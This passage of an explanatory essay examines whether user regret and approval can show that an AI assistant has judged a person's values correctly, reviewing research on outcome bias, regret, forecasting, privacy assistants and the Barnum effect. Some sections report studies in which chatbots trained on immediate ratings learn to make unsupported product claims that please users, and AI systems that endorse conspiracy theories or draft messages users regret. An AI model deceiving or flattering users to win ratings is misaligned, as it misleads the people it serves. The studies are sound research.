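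The weights can be wrong in two ways. An assistant may have acted on weights that were never Dana's, or Dana may have decided for herself in a hurry and given pleasure more weight than she thinks it deserves.

Her answers to the follow-up questions also depend on her memory of Friday. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how an event had turned out and asked what probability they would have given that outcome if they hadn't known it. They gave higher probabilities than people who hadn't been told. After an unwelcome visitor has turned up, Dana may honestly remember the risk as greater than it seemed at the time, and mistake bad luck for her own poor judgement. An assistant can guard against this by recording her beliefs and her reasons for the choice before either of them knows the outcome.

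### How much one report should count

Suppose, using invented figures, that a builder is 80% sure the weights behind Friday's decision are right. Suppose also that Dana would regret 15% of her decisions if the weights were right, since bad luck and false beliefs would still occur, and 45% if they were wrong. Out of 100 such decisions, 80 would rest on the right weights and lead to 12 regrets, and 20 would rest on the wrong ones and lead to 9. Since 12 of the 21 regrets would follow decisions based on the right weights, one report of regret lowers the builder's confidence from 80% to 57%.

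The remaining 79 decisions bring no regret, and 68 of them rest on the right weights. One report of no regret therefore raises the builder's confidence to 0.86. The change is smaller because people don't regret most decisions, even when the weights are wrong. Canceling one report of regret takes between two and three reports of no regret.

Dana regretted four of the seven evenings when she shared. If the builder treats each report as separate evidence, their confidence in weights that favour sharing falls from 0.80 to 0.15. But all four regrets may have come from a single quarrel with one friend. If the builder counts them as one regret, alongside the three evenings she was happy with, their confidence rises slightly to 0.83. A builder who treats related regrets as independent will change the weights far too readily.

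The follow-up questions make each report more useful. Suppose luck, false beliefs and changed values account for 12 percentage points of the regret rate whether the weights are right or wrong. The probability that Dana regrets a decision and blames the weights is then 0.33 if they are wrong and 0.03 if they are right, since she sometimes answers mistakenly. One such report lowers the builder's confidence in the weights from 0.80 to 0.27. If she blames bad luck instead, it stays at 0.80.

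### When a bad result makes a good decision look wrong

People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out when they judge it. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated his physician's decision to go ahead with the operation 0.85 on average when it succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

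Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the ratings by 0.70 on average. When the patients made the decision themselves, as Dana does, the difference was 0.48. The students had all the information the decision maker had, so the outcome gave them no reason to think the decision better or worse. In later experiments in the same paper, participants who were asked said outcomes shouldn't influence their ratings, but outcomes influenced them anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the bias again with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case and so couldn't repeat an earlier rating.

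These participants were judging other people's decisions, but it would be surprising if people were more detached about results they have to live with themselves.

Baron and Hershey point out that an observer can learn something from an outcome about what the decision maker knew, but nothing about how much she wanted each possible result. How Dana's evening turns out strongly affects whether she reports regret, but it is no evidence about her weights. Suppose that after a frightening encounter she would regret sharing 55% of the time if the weights were right and 65% if they were wrong. One report of regret would then lower the builder's confidence in the weights only from 0.80 to 0.77. The builder learns more if Dana regrets sharing after an evening when nothing went wrong.

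### Regrets about acting and not acting

What people regret most may also depend on when they are asked. *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) asked 32 people to think of their biggest regrets about something they had done and something they had failed to do. When considering the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but only 16% did when considering their whole lives. *The experience of regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1995) argued that the pain of a mistaken action fades fairly quickly, while regret over inaction lingers. It attributed this to people taking more steps to repair what they did, coming to idealise what they missed, and finding the worries that once held them back less convincing with time.

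Almost thirty years later, Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, put the question to 2,600 visitors at a Chicago museum. Of those who looked back over a few days, 58% regretted an action more than a failure to act, compared with 51% of those who looked back over their lives. The shift was in the same direction but much smaller than in the earlier study, perhaps because many visitors were young and had less to look back on.

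It is less clear how painful these regrets are. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) also found that adults reported more lifetime regrets about inaction, but their regrets about actions were slightly more intense, and neither kind grew or faded with time. Daniel Kahneman had objected that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. He and the two original authors partly agreed after studying the question together in *Varieties of regret*.

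For Dana, tapping "share" is an action and leaving the setting off is an inaction. If the pattern applies to such small decisions, she will report somewhat more regret about sharing in a survey the next morning than in one years later, even if her values stay the same. An app that shares by default would reverse the effect, since she would then have to act to keep her location private. But the studies covered people's biggest regrets, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a phone setting.

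### Predicting regret beforehand

An assistant might try to avoid these problems by asking Dana, before she decides, how much she would regret each option, but her forecast may be wrong. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) asked subway riders how they would feel if they missed a train narrowly or by a wide margin. Riders expected a narrow miss to add more regret and self-blame than it did for those who actually missed their trains. Students made the same mistake about narrowly losing a contest. The paper concludes that people who pay to avoid future regret may not need that protection.

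Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspected that the contest result depended on a consolation prize, which could make a loss feel like a small win. In their version, without the prize, students who narrowly lost reported more regret (146 on the 225-millimetre line) than students who only imagined narrowly losing (104). They excluded 12 students who narrowly lost but doubted the instructions, and those students felt less regret. Including them would lower the 146 to about 125, which weakens the reversal.

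The students' later behaviour was consistent with this. In a card game that followed, 78% of those who had narrowly lost declined to risk their winnings on one more card, compared with 33% of those who had imagined narrowly losing. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people predicted more regret than they felt about a failed negotiation and, in a second study, slightly less than they felt about their coursework marks. An assistant can't correct these errors by lowering every forecast, because people sometimes predict too little regret.

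### Regret about departing from custom

Regret also depends on what other people would have done. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who needs help with a report. In different versions of the story, the employee uses an AI tool or asks a senior analyst, and either follows or departs from what others at the firm usually do. The client is always disappointed. Participants then completed the Decision Regret Scale as if they were the employee.

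Using AI added 0.89 to regret on a five-point scale, or about 22 points out of 100, while departing from custom added about 6 points. Using AI added 28 points when colleagues or the boss usually asked an analyst, and 16 when they usually used AI. Participants also expressed regret more often in their written comments when the employee had chosen AI over the expert.

The task and the client's reaction were the same throughout, so these differences don't come from how much the employee valued a good report. One participant wrote that they had thought AI could do a senior analyst's job and were wrong, which is regret about a false belief. Another mentioned going against the company's usual procedure. A builder who read every regretted use of AI as a sign of wrong weights would misinterpret both. But the participants only imagined regretting a choice that the researchers had assigned to them,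 and imagined regret can differ from what people feel after a real decision. The study also didn't measure how often people regret following real AI advice.

### The option she didn't take

A person who regrets a decision compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and usually has to guess the latter. The students in the pricing game needed a computer to tell them that the order they had rejected was correct. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with monetary gambles, people rated a decision as better when they learned that the rejected option had turned out badly. In the consulting story, participants had to judge for themselves whether the senior analyst would have written a better report, because they weren't told.

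Dana can more easily find out what she lost by staying private than what she lost by sharing. If she stays private, her friends' photographs show her the evening she missed. If she shares, she doesn't see the company that bought her location data, and any harm may come years later with no obvious link to Friday. She could therefore report too much regret about staying private and too little about sharing, even if she cares more about privacy. Asking only about the evenings when she shared would create the opposite problem, because a builder would never hear about the evenings when she stayed private and wished she had gone out. An assistant can reduce the imbalance by asking about both kinds of evening and telling her what it knows about where her data went.

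### When she reports no regret

If Dana has no regrets a month later, the decision may have suited her, or she may have got used to the result. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that people fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of bad events and recover from them. People overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up, and university teachers made the same mistake about the five years after being denied tenure. Someone who has adapted may report no regret about a decision that went against her values.

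Adaptation makes a lack of regret much less informative. Suppose Dana is only a fifth as likely to report regret after a month as she is the next morning, so the probability falls from 0.15 to 0.03 if the weights are right and from 0.45 to 0.09 if they are wrong. A report of no regret now raises the builder's confidence only from 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.86 before. A report of regret still lowers it to 0.57, because regret remains three times as likely when the weights are wrong. The builder should therefore take regret after a month as seriously as regret the next morning, but treat a lack of regret by then as almost no evidence that the weights are right.

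## Studies of regret after following AI advice and recommendations

Suppose Dana shares her location because an assistant recommended it, and regrets it the next day. The assistant may have told her something false about the app or given her privacy too little weight. So far, studies of regret after AI advice have been much better at detecting false information than misjudged values.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

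Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a chatbot's answers and it learns to produce more of the kind they preferred. People usually give these ratings as soon as a conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is too early to judge advice, because its value depends on what happens after someone follows it. At that point, a user can only predict the outcome, and her prediction depends largely on what the chatbot has just told her.

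Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. Buying a television that has it scores 1, buying one that doesn't scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. The listing for the cheapest model doesn't give the resolution. If the chatbot tells her this, she may think the chances are even, so her forecast for buying it is 0. If the chatbot says the television is 8K and she is 90% sure that's right, her forecast rises to 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1). The television is the same in both cases, but a chatbot rewarded for her forecast gains 0.8 by making a claim it had no evidence for. If the reward depends on a rating she gives after switching the television on, the claim no longer helps the chatbot.

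Liang and colleagues therefore had evaluators rate the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome. The chatbot advises a customer, the customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by exaggerating. The simulation may still contain mistakes, and the chatbot could learn to give bad advice from them, but it can't make those mistakes larger to raise its rating.

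A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customers and the evaluators during training. When it gave its ratings immediately, simulated satisfaction rose as training went on, while the real value of the purchases fell and eventually dropped below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to buy nothing.

The researchers then tried two chatbots on 200 people in the United States. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after simulated outcomes. Ten people used each chatbot in each of 10 shopping scenarios. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated its service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then gave the service a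 second, hindsight rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Decisions are scored as in the television example, except that buying a suitable product scores less than 1 if a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots about equally good. People's initial satisfaction was not significantly correlated with the quality of their decisions for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but it was for the other chatbot.

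Returns reveal only some mistakes. If a chatbot talks someone out of buying a suitable television, she has nothing to return, and in this study non-buyers learned nothing new before their second rating. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary shopping, because participants received $1.10 for about five minutes' work and neither buying nor returning a product cost them anything.

The larger limitation is that the researchers assigned participants their preferences. Nobody had to work out whether a customer cared more about picture quality or price, so the chatbots could not misjudge a person's values. The regret in this experiment therefore came from false beliefs about products. If a chatbot had described every television accurately but recommended a cheap one to someone who cared mostly about the picture, the experiment would not have detected the mistake.

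Liang and colleagues checked their simulated evaluator against 30 people in each of 10 further scenarios. In all 10, most people preferred the same chatbot as the language model did. This supports using the simulation to represent a typical customer, but a majority vote leaves out the people who disagreed. The researchers suggest tailoring simulated outcomes to individual users in future work. Tailoring them to Dana would require a model of her values to judge which outcomes she would be glad of, and any error in that model would carry over into the ratings.

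### Regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each harm.

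| Type of potential | Definition | Example rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could give the user false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

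A person can suffer one kind of distortion without the others. In an example from the paper, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her values even though she understood the facts and knew what she cared about.

One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This standard is lenient, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

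Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they discussed software development (under 1%).

The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. To count as actual action distortion, a conversation had to show that the user took a specific action because of the AI, and that she regretted it, resented it or recognised that it didn't reflect her own judgment or values. Regret about a friend's advice, or about something the user did before consulting the AI, didn't count. The classifier had to label unclear cases "unknown". It found actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, about 270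 of the 1.5 million, and actual reality distortion in 0.048%, about 720. It found no cases of actual value judgment distortion.

Counting only regrets linked to the AI removes many irrelevant ones, but it doesn't fully separate misjudged values from bad results. The classifier's instructions exclude free choices that simply turned out badly. Yet one of their examples of a qualifying statement is "I sent that message you drafted and now my relationship is damaged". That message may have been exactly what the user wanted to say, and the other person may have reacted unreasonably.

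In one group of about 50 conversations, the AI had written or helped write messages that users sent to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many users immediately regretted sending them. A language model summarized the group to protect users' privacy, and the summary includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrations rather than exact quotations. If the phrases reflect what people wrote, these users were objecting that the messages didn't represent them, which is much closer to a complaint about misjudged values than anything in the shopping experiment. But many of the messages led to arguments or rejection, and people may disown a message more readily once it has failed.

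In another group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that the AI had endorsed. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Anyone who relied on regret to find harmful advice would have counted these people as satisfied.

### Approval and later harm

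Sharma and colleagues also examined about 564,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, for all three kinds of distortion. This fits the shopping experiment, in which people were satisfied with bad advice until they learned the outcome.

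When there were signs of actual harm, approval fell well below average for action distortion and value judgment distortion but remained above average for reality distortion. This second set of conversations did include some cases of actual value judgment distortion.

Approval was low for action and value judgment distortion partly because of how the researchers defined them. A conversation normally qualified only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, and a user who has just done so is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The low approval therefore doesn't show that ratings reliably fall when advice does harm. The result for reality distortion is more informative, because a conversation could qualify even if the user expressed no regret. It suggests that people often approve of conversations that have misled them.

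The ratings can't show why people approved or how they would have rated a more careful answer. A user might have liked the AI's sympathy while ignoring its verdict on her partner. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't.

High approval does not prove that training on people's preferences makes a chatbot more harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected among them using a preference model, which scores answers for use in training. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and selecting those it scored highest changed the share of disempowering answers little. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, training on immediate ratings steadily made the advice worse. One possible reason is that their evaluator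 was asked only which shop's service was more satisfactory, a narrower standard than the preference model's.

### What a single transcript leaves out

A user may regret following a chatbot's advice days later and never tell the chatbot. If she does, it may be in a new conversation, and Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not link her regret to the conversation in which she got the advice. They also had no record of what users valued beforehand, so they could identify an action as out of character only if the user said so.

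For these reasons, the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably lower bounds. The figures miss any regret that users kept to themselves, but they may also include false positives. The analysis of action distortion potential drew on 13,172 conversations rated moderate or severe. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1% of these as actual harm, about 130 of the 270 reported cases would be false. Errors of both kinds are likely, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.018%.

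Transcripts can't record most of what people do with personal advice from an AI, but researchers can survey people after they have had time to act. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

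According to the paper, the advice didn't improve people's well-being, but this doesn't mean they regretted following it. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may be no happier two weeks later and still be glad she left. She may also feel better for reasons unrelated to the advice. Researchers who want to know how people feel about the decision have to ask them about it directly.

### Permissions and disclosures

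An older field study came closer to Dana's problem with her location. In 2016, smartphone users already had more privacy settings than they could manage. *Personalized Privacy Assistants*, a poster about the project, estimates that someone with 50 apps might have to decide on 100 or more permissions. The researchers built an assistant that asked each user a few questions, matched her to a profile of like-minded people, and recommended settings based on that profile. *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, an earlier draft of their paper, describes how they collected the privacy preferences of 84 Android users to build the recommendations.

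Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Follow My Recommendations*, then tested the assistant with 72 people on their own phones. Users accepted 78.7% of its recommendations. Over the following days, the assistant sent daily reminders encouraging them to review their settings. Users engaged with the reminders but changed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted. They therefore accepted and kept about 75 of every 100 recommendations.

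The reminders make the low reversal rate more meaningful, because users with repeated chances to reconsider were less likely to keep a setting because they forgot about it. They may still have trusted the assistant too much, or never found out what the apps did with their data.

The two percentages also don't measure how much the assistant had learned about each person, since some of its recommendations would have suited almost anyone. A better measure would cover only the recommendations that differed between profiles. The participants may have been unusual, since the public version of the app ran only on "rooted" phones, whose owners have removed some of the manufacturer's restrictions and probably know more about phone settings than most people.

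Later research has asked whether people regret what they tell an AI system. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey the participant had completed beforehand.

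Regret about sharing information or about decisions made during the study was 0.08 standard deviations higher with conversation summaries, and 0.13 higher with the survey profile, than with the version that kept no information. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper suggests at one point that survey profiles may increase regret, but a 95% confidence interval computed from its figures runs from slightly below zero to about 0.3 standard deviations. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

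People may also fail to regret a disclosure because they didn't notice making it. Participants whose chatbot received earlier summaries disclosed personal information 3.34 times on average, compared with 3.04 for those whose chatbot kept nothing, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their disclosures also increased faster from one session to the next. Yet the groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had disclosed. If the difference is real, the chatbot's memory led people to reveal more without realising it, and asking them about regret would not detect this.

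At the end, participants could ask the researchers to delete everything they had shared. The paper mentions one person who had data removed, and that person hadn't finished the study. Asking for deletion is a rough sign of regret, like returning a product, but a single reported removal isn't strong evidence that the other participants were content. They had shared the information with researchers bound by an ethics review, and nothing bad had yet come of it. Dana might feel differently about the same disclosure if an advertiser quoted it back to her a year later.

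### Which study could detect a misjudged value

If Dana regrets following her assistant's advice, its builder needs to know whether different advice would have prevented the regret, and whether the advice was wrong about her values or about the facts. Liang and colleagues can answer the first question for their shoppers, because they assigned the chatbots at random and the groups were otherwise alike, but they can't tell whether the chatbots misjudged anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues found people who felt that an AI had led them to act out of character in situations that mattered to them. This is good evidence that such regret occurs, but it doesn't show whether these people would have regretted a message they wrote themselves. The permission study followed real settings on people's own phones for days. Its reversal rate is a useful warning sign for a builder, but a low rate could mean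 either that the recommendations were good or that nobody noticed the harm.

An experiment could combine these strengths by assigning Dana and other participants to one of two assistants. Both assistants would give the same accurate description of an app, but one would recommend a setting using the participant's own estimated weights and the other would use an average person's weights. Participants would make a real decision, and some weeks later the researchers would ask whether they regretted it and whether it had undervalued something they already cared about. Because everyone would have received the same facts, a difference in regret between the two groups would have to come from the weights.

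Such an experiment needs careful design because the two assistants would usually make the same recommendation. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that people regret 15% of decisions based on the right weights and 45% of those based on the wrong ones. Suppose also that using the average person's weights changes the recommendation in only one decision in five. The regret rates would then be 15% and 21%. Researchers would need about 640 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they included only decisions on which the assistants disagreed, the rates would be 15% and 45%, and they would need only about 33 people in each group.

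## Asking people whether an inferred value profile is right

If a builder waits for Dana to regret something, they discover that the value model is wrong only after it has done her some harm. They can find out sooner by asking her whether the assistant has ranked her values correctly before it acts on the ranking. But her approval is weak evidence unless she would have rejected a wrong ranking, and people accept wrong descriptions of themselves surprisingly often.

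### Four ways to ask

The assistant could show Dana its whole profile of her and ask how accurate it is. It could break the profile into statements and have her mark each one true or false, or edit it. It could show her two profiles and ask which one is hers. Or it could answer a question in her name and ask whether she would have answered the same way.

People can rate a model of themselves as highly accurate overall while rejecting many of its individual statements. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns records of what someone does on a computer into statements about them, each with a confidence score. In one study, 18 people gave the system 200 of their emails each and then marked a sample of its statements as true or false. They accepted 76% of the statements, but when asked how accurate the statements were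 overall, they gave an average rating of 6.47 out of 7.

Asking people to mark statements true or false can also miss differences between models. Each participant judged ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. One simpler version could not search its earlier statements about the person, and the other could neither search nor revise them. Participants accepted 76% of the full system's statements and 73% and 74% of the simpler versions' statements, which is too close to tell the three apart. But when participants ranked the three versions, the full system won 62% of its comparisons, while the simpler versions won 46% and 42%.

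One reason is that a statement can be true but uninformative. Shaikh and colleagues give the example that the user is using their computer. The statements participants accepted include one that the person values their privacy and another that the person knows investments can lose money. Most adults would accept both, and neither would help an assistant decide anything.

Participants' answers can also be used to check the system's confidence scores. Participants accepted every statement with the top score, but the other scores tended to be too low. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the participant's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 it would have received by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76.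 In a second study, five people let the system analyse their screens for five days. They accepted 79% of its statements, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. An assistant that used these scores to decide when to check with its user would ask about many things it already had right.

### A questionnaire filled in from a month of chats

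Yun and colleagues used all four methods with the 20 people who had texted their chatbot for about a month. The chatbot, Day, posed as a human friend, and each person sent it 159 messages on average. The researchers wanted values to come up naturally, so Day's basic instructions didn't mention them. But another language model planned each session from the person's earlier messages, and one version of its instructions told it to consider the person's motivations, fears and values. The chats may therefore have revealed more than ordinary small talk would.

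Participants also completed a questionnaire that Schwartz developed to measure values. It has 57 statements, such as "It is important to her to be wealthy", with three for each of 19 values. People rate each statement from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then filled in the same questionnaire for each person based on their chats.

The model's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match about 17% of answers exactly and come within one point of at most half, so the chats probably helped. How much they helped is harder to tell, because a program that used only typical answers might also do well. For the three statements about forming one's own views, the model was within one point 75% of the time, but weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for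 perfect agreement, was only 0.01. Most participants probably rated these statements highly, so a high guess was usually close even though it didn't distinguish one person from another. Weighted kappa averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values and was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

The rank correlation between the model's value scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of this agreement may reflect priorities that most people share, such as caring more about helping friends than about controlling others. Testing an average profile against the participants' scores, as Xu and colleagues did, would show how much. Giving participants the questionnaire a second time would show how closely their own answers match, for comparison with the model.

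Participants next saw two unlabelled charts, one from their own survey answers and one from the model's, and chose the one that better represented their values. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart from their own answers. If the charts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. With so few people, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

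The survey wasn't a perfect standard either. One of the five who preferred the model's chart realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she had chosen the middle of the scale too often. But one participant who preferred her survey explained that she had shown the chatbot only small parts of herself.

In another blind test, a language model answered five questions in each participant's name. One question was about wealth, and another was about community versus individual freedom. Participants had written the other three as questions they would ask a potential friend. The model wrote four answers to each question, each based on different information, and participants rated how much each answer was like them.

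| What the model used | "Like me" score, all questions | Score on the person's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 77% | 77% |
| Survey scores | 73% | 72% |
| Random values | 51% | 54% |
| Opposite of the person's apparent values | 35% | 25% |

The percentages are average ratings on a six-point scale, converted so that the lowest rating is 0% and the highest is 100%. A score of 77% is therefore an average rating of about 4.8, where 5 means "like me", rather than the share of answers that were right.

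Answers from random values scored 51%, though they contained no information about the person. Some participants gave them middling ratings because they were pleasant or general enough to suit almost any values. Answers from the chats scored 77%, and the 26-point difference is a better measure of what the model had learned than the full score. The chats scored only four points higher than the survey, a small lead for 20 people, and the survey scored slightly higher on the wealth question.

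Tone probably affected these ratings too. When the model used a person's chats, it imitated how they text, and participants commented on style more than on anything else. In one published example, the answer based on chats begins "Hmm, that's a tough one", while the opposite answer contains the phrase "I would posit". A participant could reject the second without considering which values it expressed. Yun and colleagues knew that the ratings combined style and substance, so they also looked at participants' reasons for their ratings. A builder who wants to test only Dana's values should have the model write every answer in the same style.

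A high rating for one answer doesn't always mean the person rejects the opposite one. One participant gave 6 out of 6 both to an answer based on his chats and to its supposed opposite, and said the two didn't contradict each other. He may well have been right. People can value both community and freedom, and an assistant learns which matters more to them only if they have to give up some of one for the other.

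All the participants were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. Many were starting degrees or careers, or moving to another country. Yun and colleagues suspect the sample included too few people who put tradition or security first. The model tended to underestimate tradition, so it might have done worse with such people.

### A participant who doubted his own answer

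The same participant, a PhD student, rated the importance of his country being secure and stable at 5 out of 6. The model had predicted 2. Its explanation, written as if he were speaking, was that this was "not really something I think about". When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

He may have learned from the explanation how little he cared about having a stable country, which is easy to call important on a questionnaire. He also said that his chats revealed a wish to be rich that he had been talking himself out of, and that the model was sometimes closer to his real position than his own answers were.

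But the model had little evidence for its 2. The subject had never come up in his chats, and the model treated that as a lack of interest. People who live in a stable country rarely have reason to discuss its stability with a friend. His reaction confirms only that he doesn't think about the subject, and he could still care about it a great deal. Yun and colleagues see this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

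National security had not come up explicitly in another participant's chats either, but the model correctly predicted his answer of 5 from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed by how precise this was. The model's explanations could therefore sound convincing whether or not its prediction matched the person's answer.

A simple follow-up would be to ask the student the same question a few weeks later, mixed in with other questions and without the explanation. If he went back to 5, the explanation probably swayed him only for the moment. If he stayed at 2, he could have had a lasting insight, or the explanation could have persuaded him for good.

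An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give some participants the model's explanation for the score it had inferred, and others an equally fluent explanation for a score chosen at random. Suppose people moved 1.0 point towards the inferred score and 0.8 points towards the random one. Most of the movement would then come from reading any plausible explanation, and only 0.2 points from the model's inference about them. The researchers would have to reveal the false explanations afterwards, so that nobody kept a mistaken idea of their own values.

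The student's choices would provide separate evidence. For example, he might have to choose between a candidate who promises more money for national defence and one who promises more for universities. A model that gives security a 5 could predict a different choice from one that gives it a 2. A single vote would prove little, since he might like one candidate for other reasons, but several such choices would help show which score fits him better.

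### Descriptions that fit everyone

In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test. A week later, he handed each of them a personality sketch that was supposedly based on their results. All the students received the same sketch, which Forer had assembled from a newsstand astrology book. One of its statements was that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, which is true of nearly everyone. The students rated the sketch's accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and repetitions in the 1970s and 1980s averaged 4.2. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

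Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, objected to testing a description of a client by asking the client to evaluate it. He argued that the client's confirmation is useless when the description is true of everybody, but can give the person who wrote it a false sense of security. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review of later research, adds that clients may praise a clinician more for vague, general statements than for accurate, specific ones. A company that trained an assistant to write profiles its users approve of could end up with similarly vague profiles. Dana would agree that she values her privacy but also enjoys her friends' company, but the assistant couldn't use that to decide what to do on Friday.

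Such agreement is weak evidence that a profile is right. As an invented example, suppose a builder is 80% sure that a profile of Dana is right, and that Dana would accept a right profile 90% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. If she accepts the profile, the builder's confidence should rise only to 84%. If she rejects it, the builder's confidence should fall to 57%. Her rejection is more informative because she accepts most profiles, whether they are right or wrong.

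Dana's approval of the inferred profile is more informative if she has to choose between it and a foil, a deliberately wrong profile shown beside it, because she can't simply approve of both. Suppose she would pick the inferred profile 90% of the time if it is right and half the time if it is no better than the foil. If the builder starts out 80% confident that the profile is right, her picking it raises that confidence to 88%, and her picking the foil lowers it to 44%.

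These figures depend on how hard the foil is to reject. Yun and colleagues made opposite charts by reversing the person's scores, so that a value two points above her average moved to two points below it. Someone who cares deeply about her family could reject such a chart without considering the other 18 values. Random values make a somewhat harder foil, and the profile of an average person or a similar user is harder still. The best foil for testing Dana's assistant would differ from the assistant's profile only where the difference changes what the assistant does, for instance by swapping the weights on privacy and pleasure.

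Dana is unlikely to know whether her weight on privacy is 0.3 or 0.5, so the assistant could describe what it would do with each set of weights, such as sharing her location with friends on most evenings or only when she asks. It should also remove biographical details that would reveal which profile is hers. In the study by Yun and colleagues, one answer felt personal to a participant because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. She would have recognised those details even if the answer had misrepresented her values.

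Someone guessing between two profiles has a 50% chance of picking the right one. The assistant could instead show Dana ten pairs of statements, each with one statement about her and one about a different user. Someone guessing would get nine or more pairs right only about 1% of the time. The statements should come from separate inferences, because otherwise Dana might get several pairs right by recognising a single fact about herself.

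The assistant should also hide where each profile came from until Dana has chosen. Forer's students thought a psychologist had written their sketches from their own test results, which gave them a reason to trust what they read. A label such as "Based on your last six months of activity" could have a similar effect on Dana. Yun and colleagues hid the labels on their charts, though participants could still have recognised their own survey answers.

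### Defending an answer one never gave

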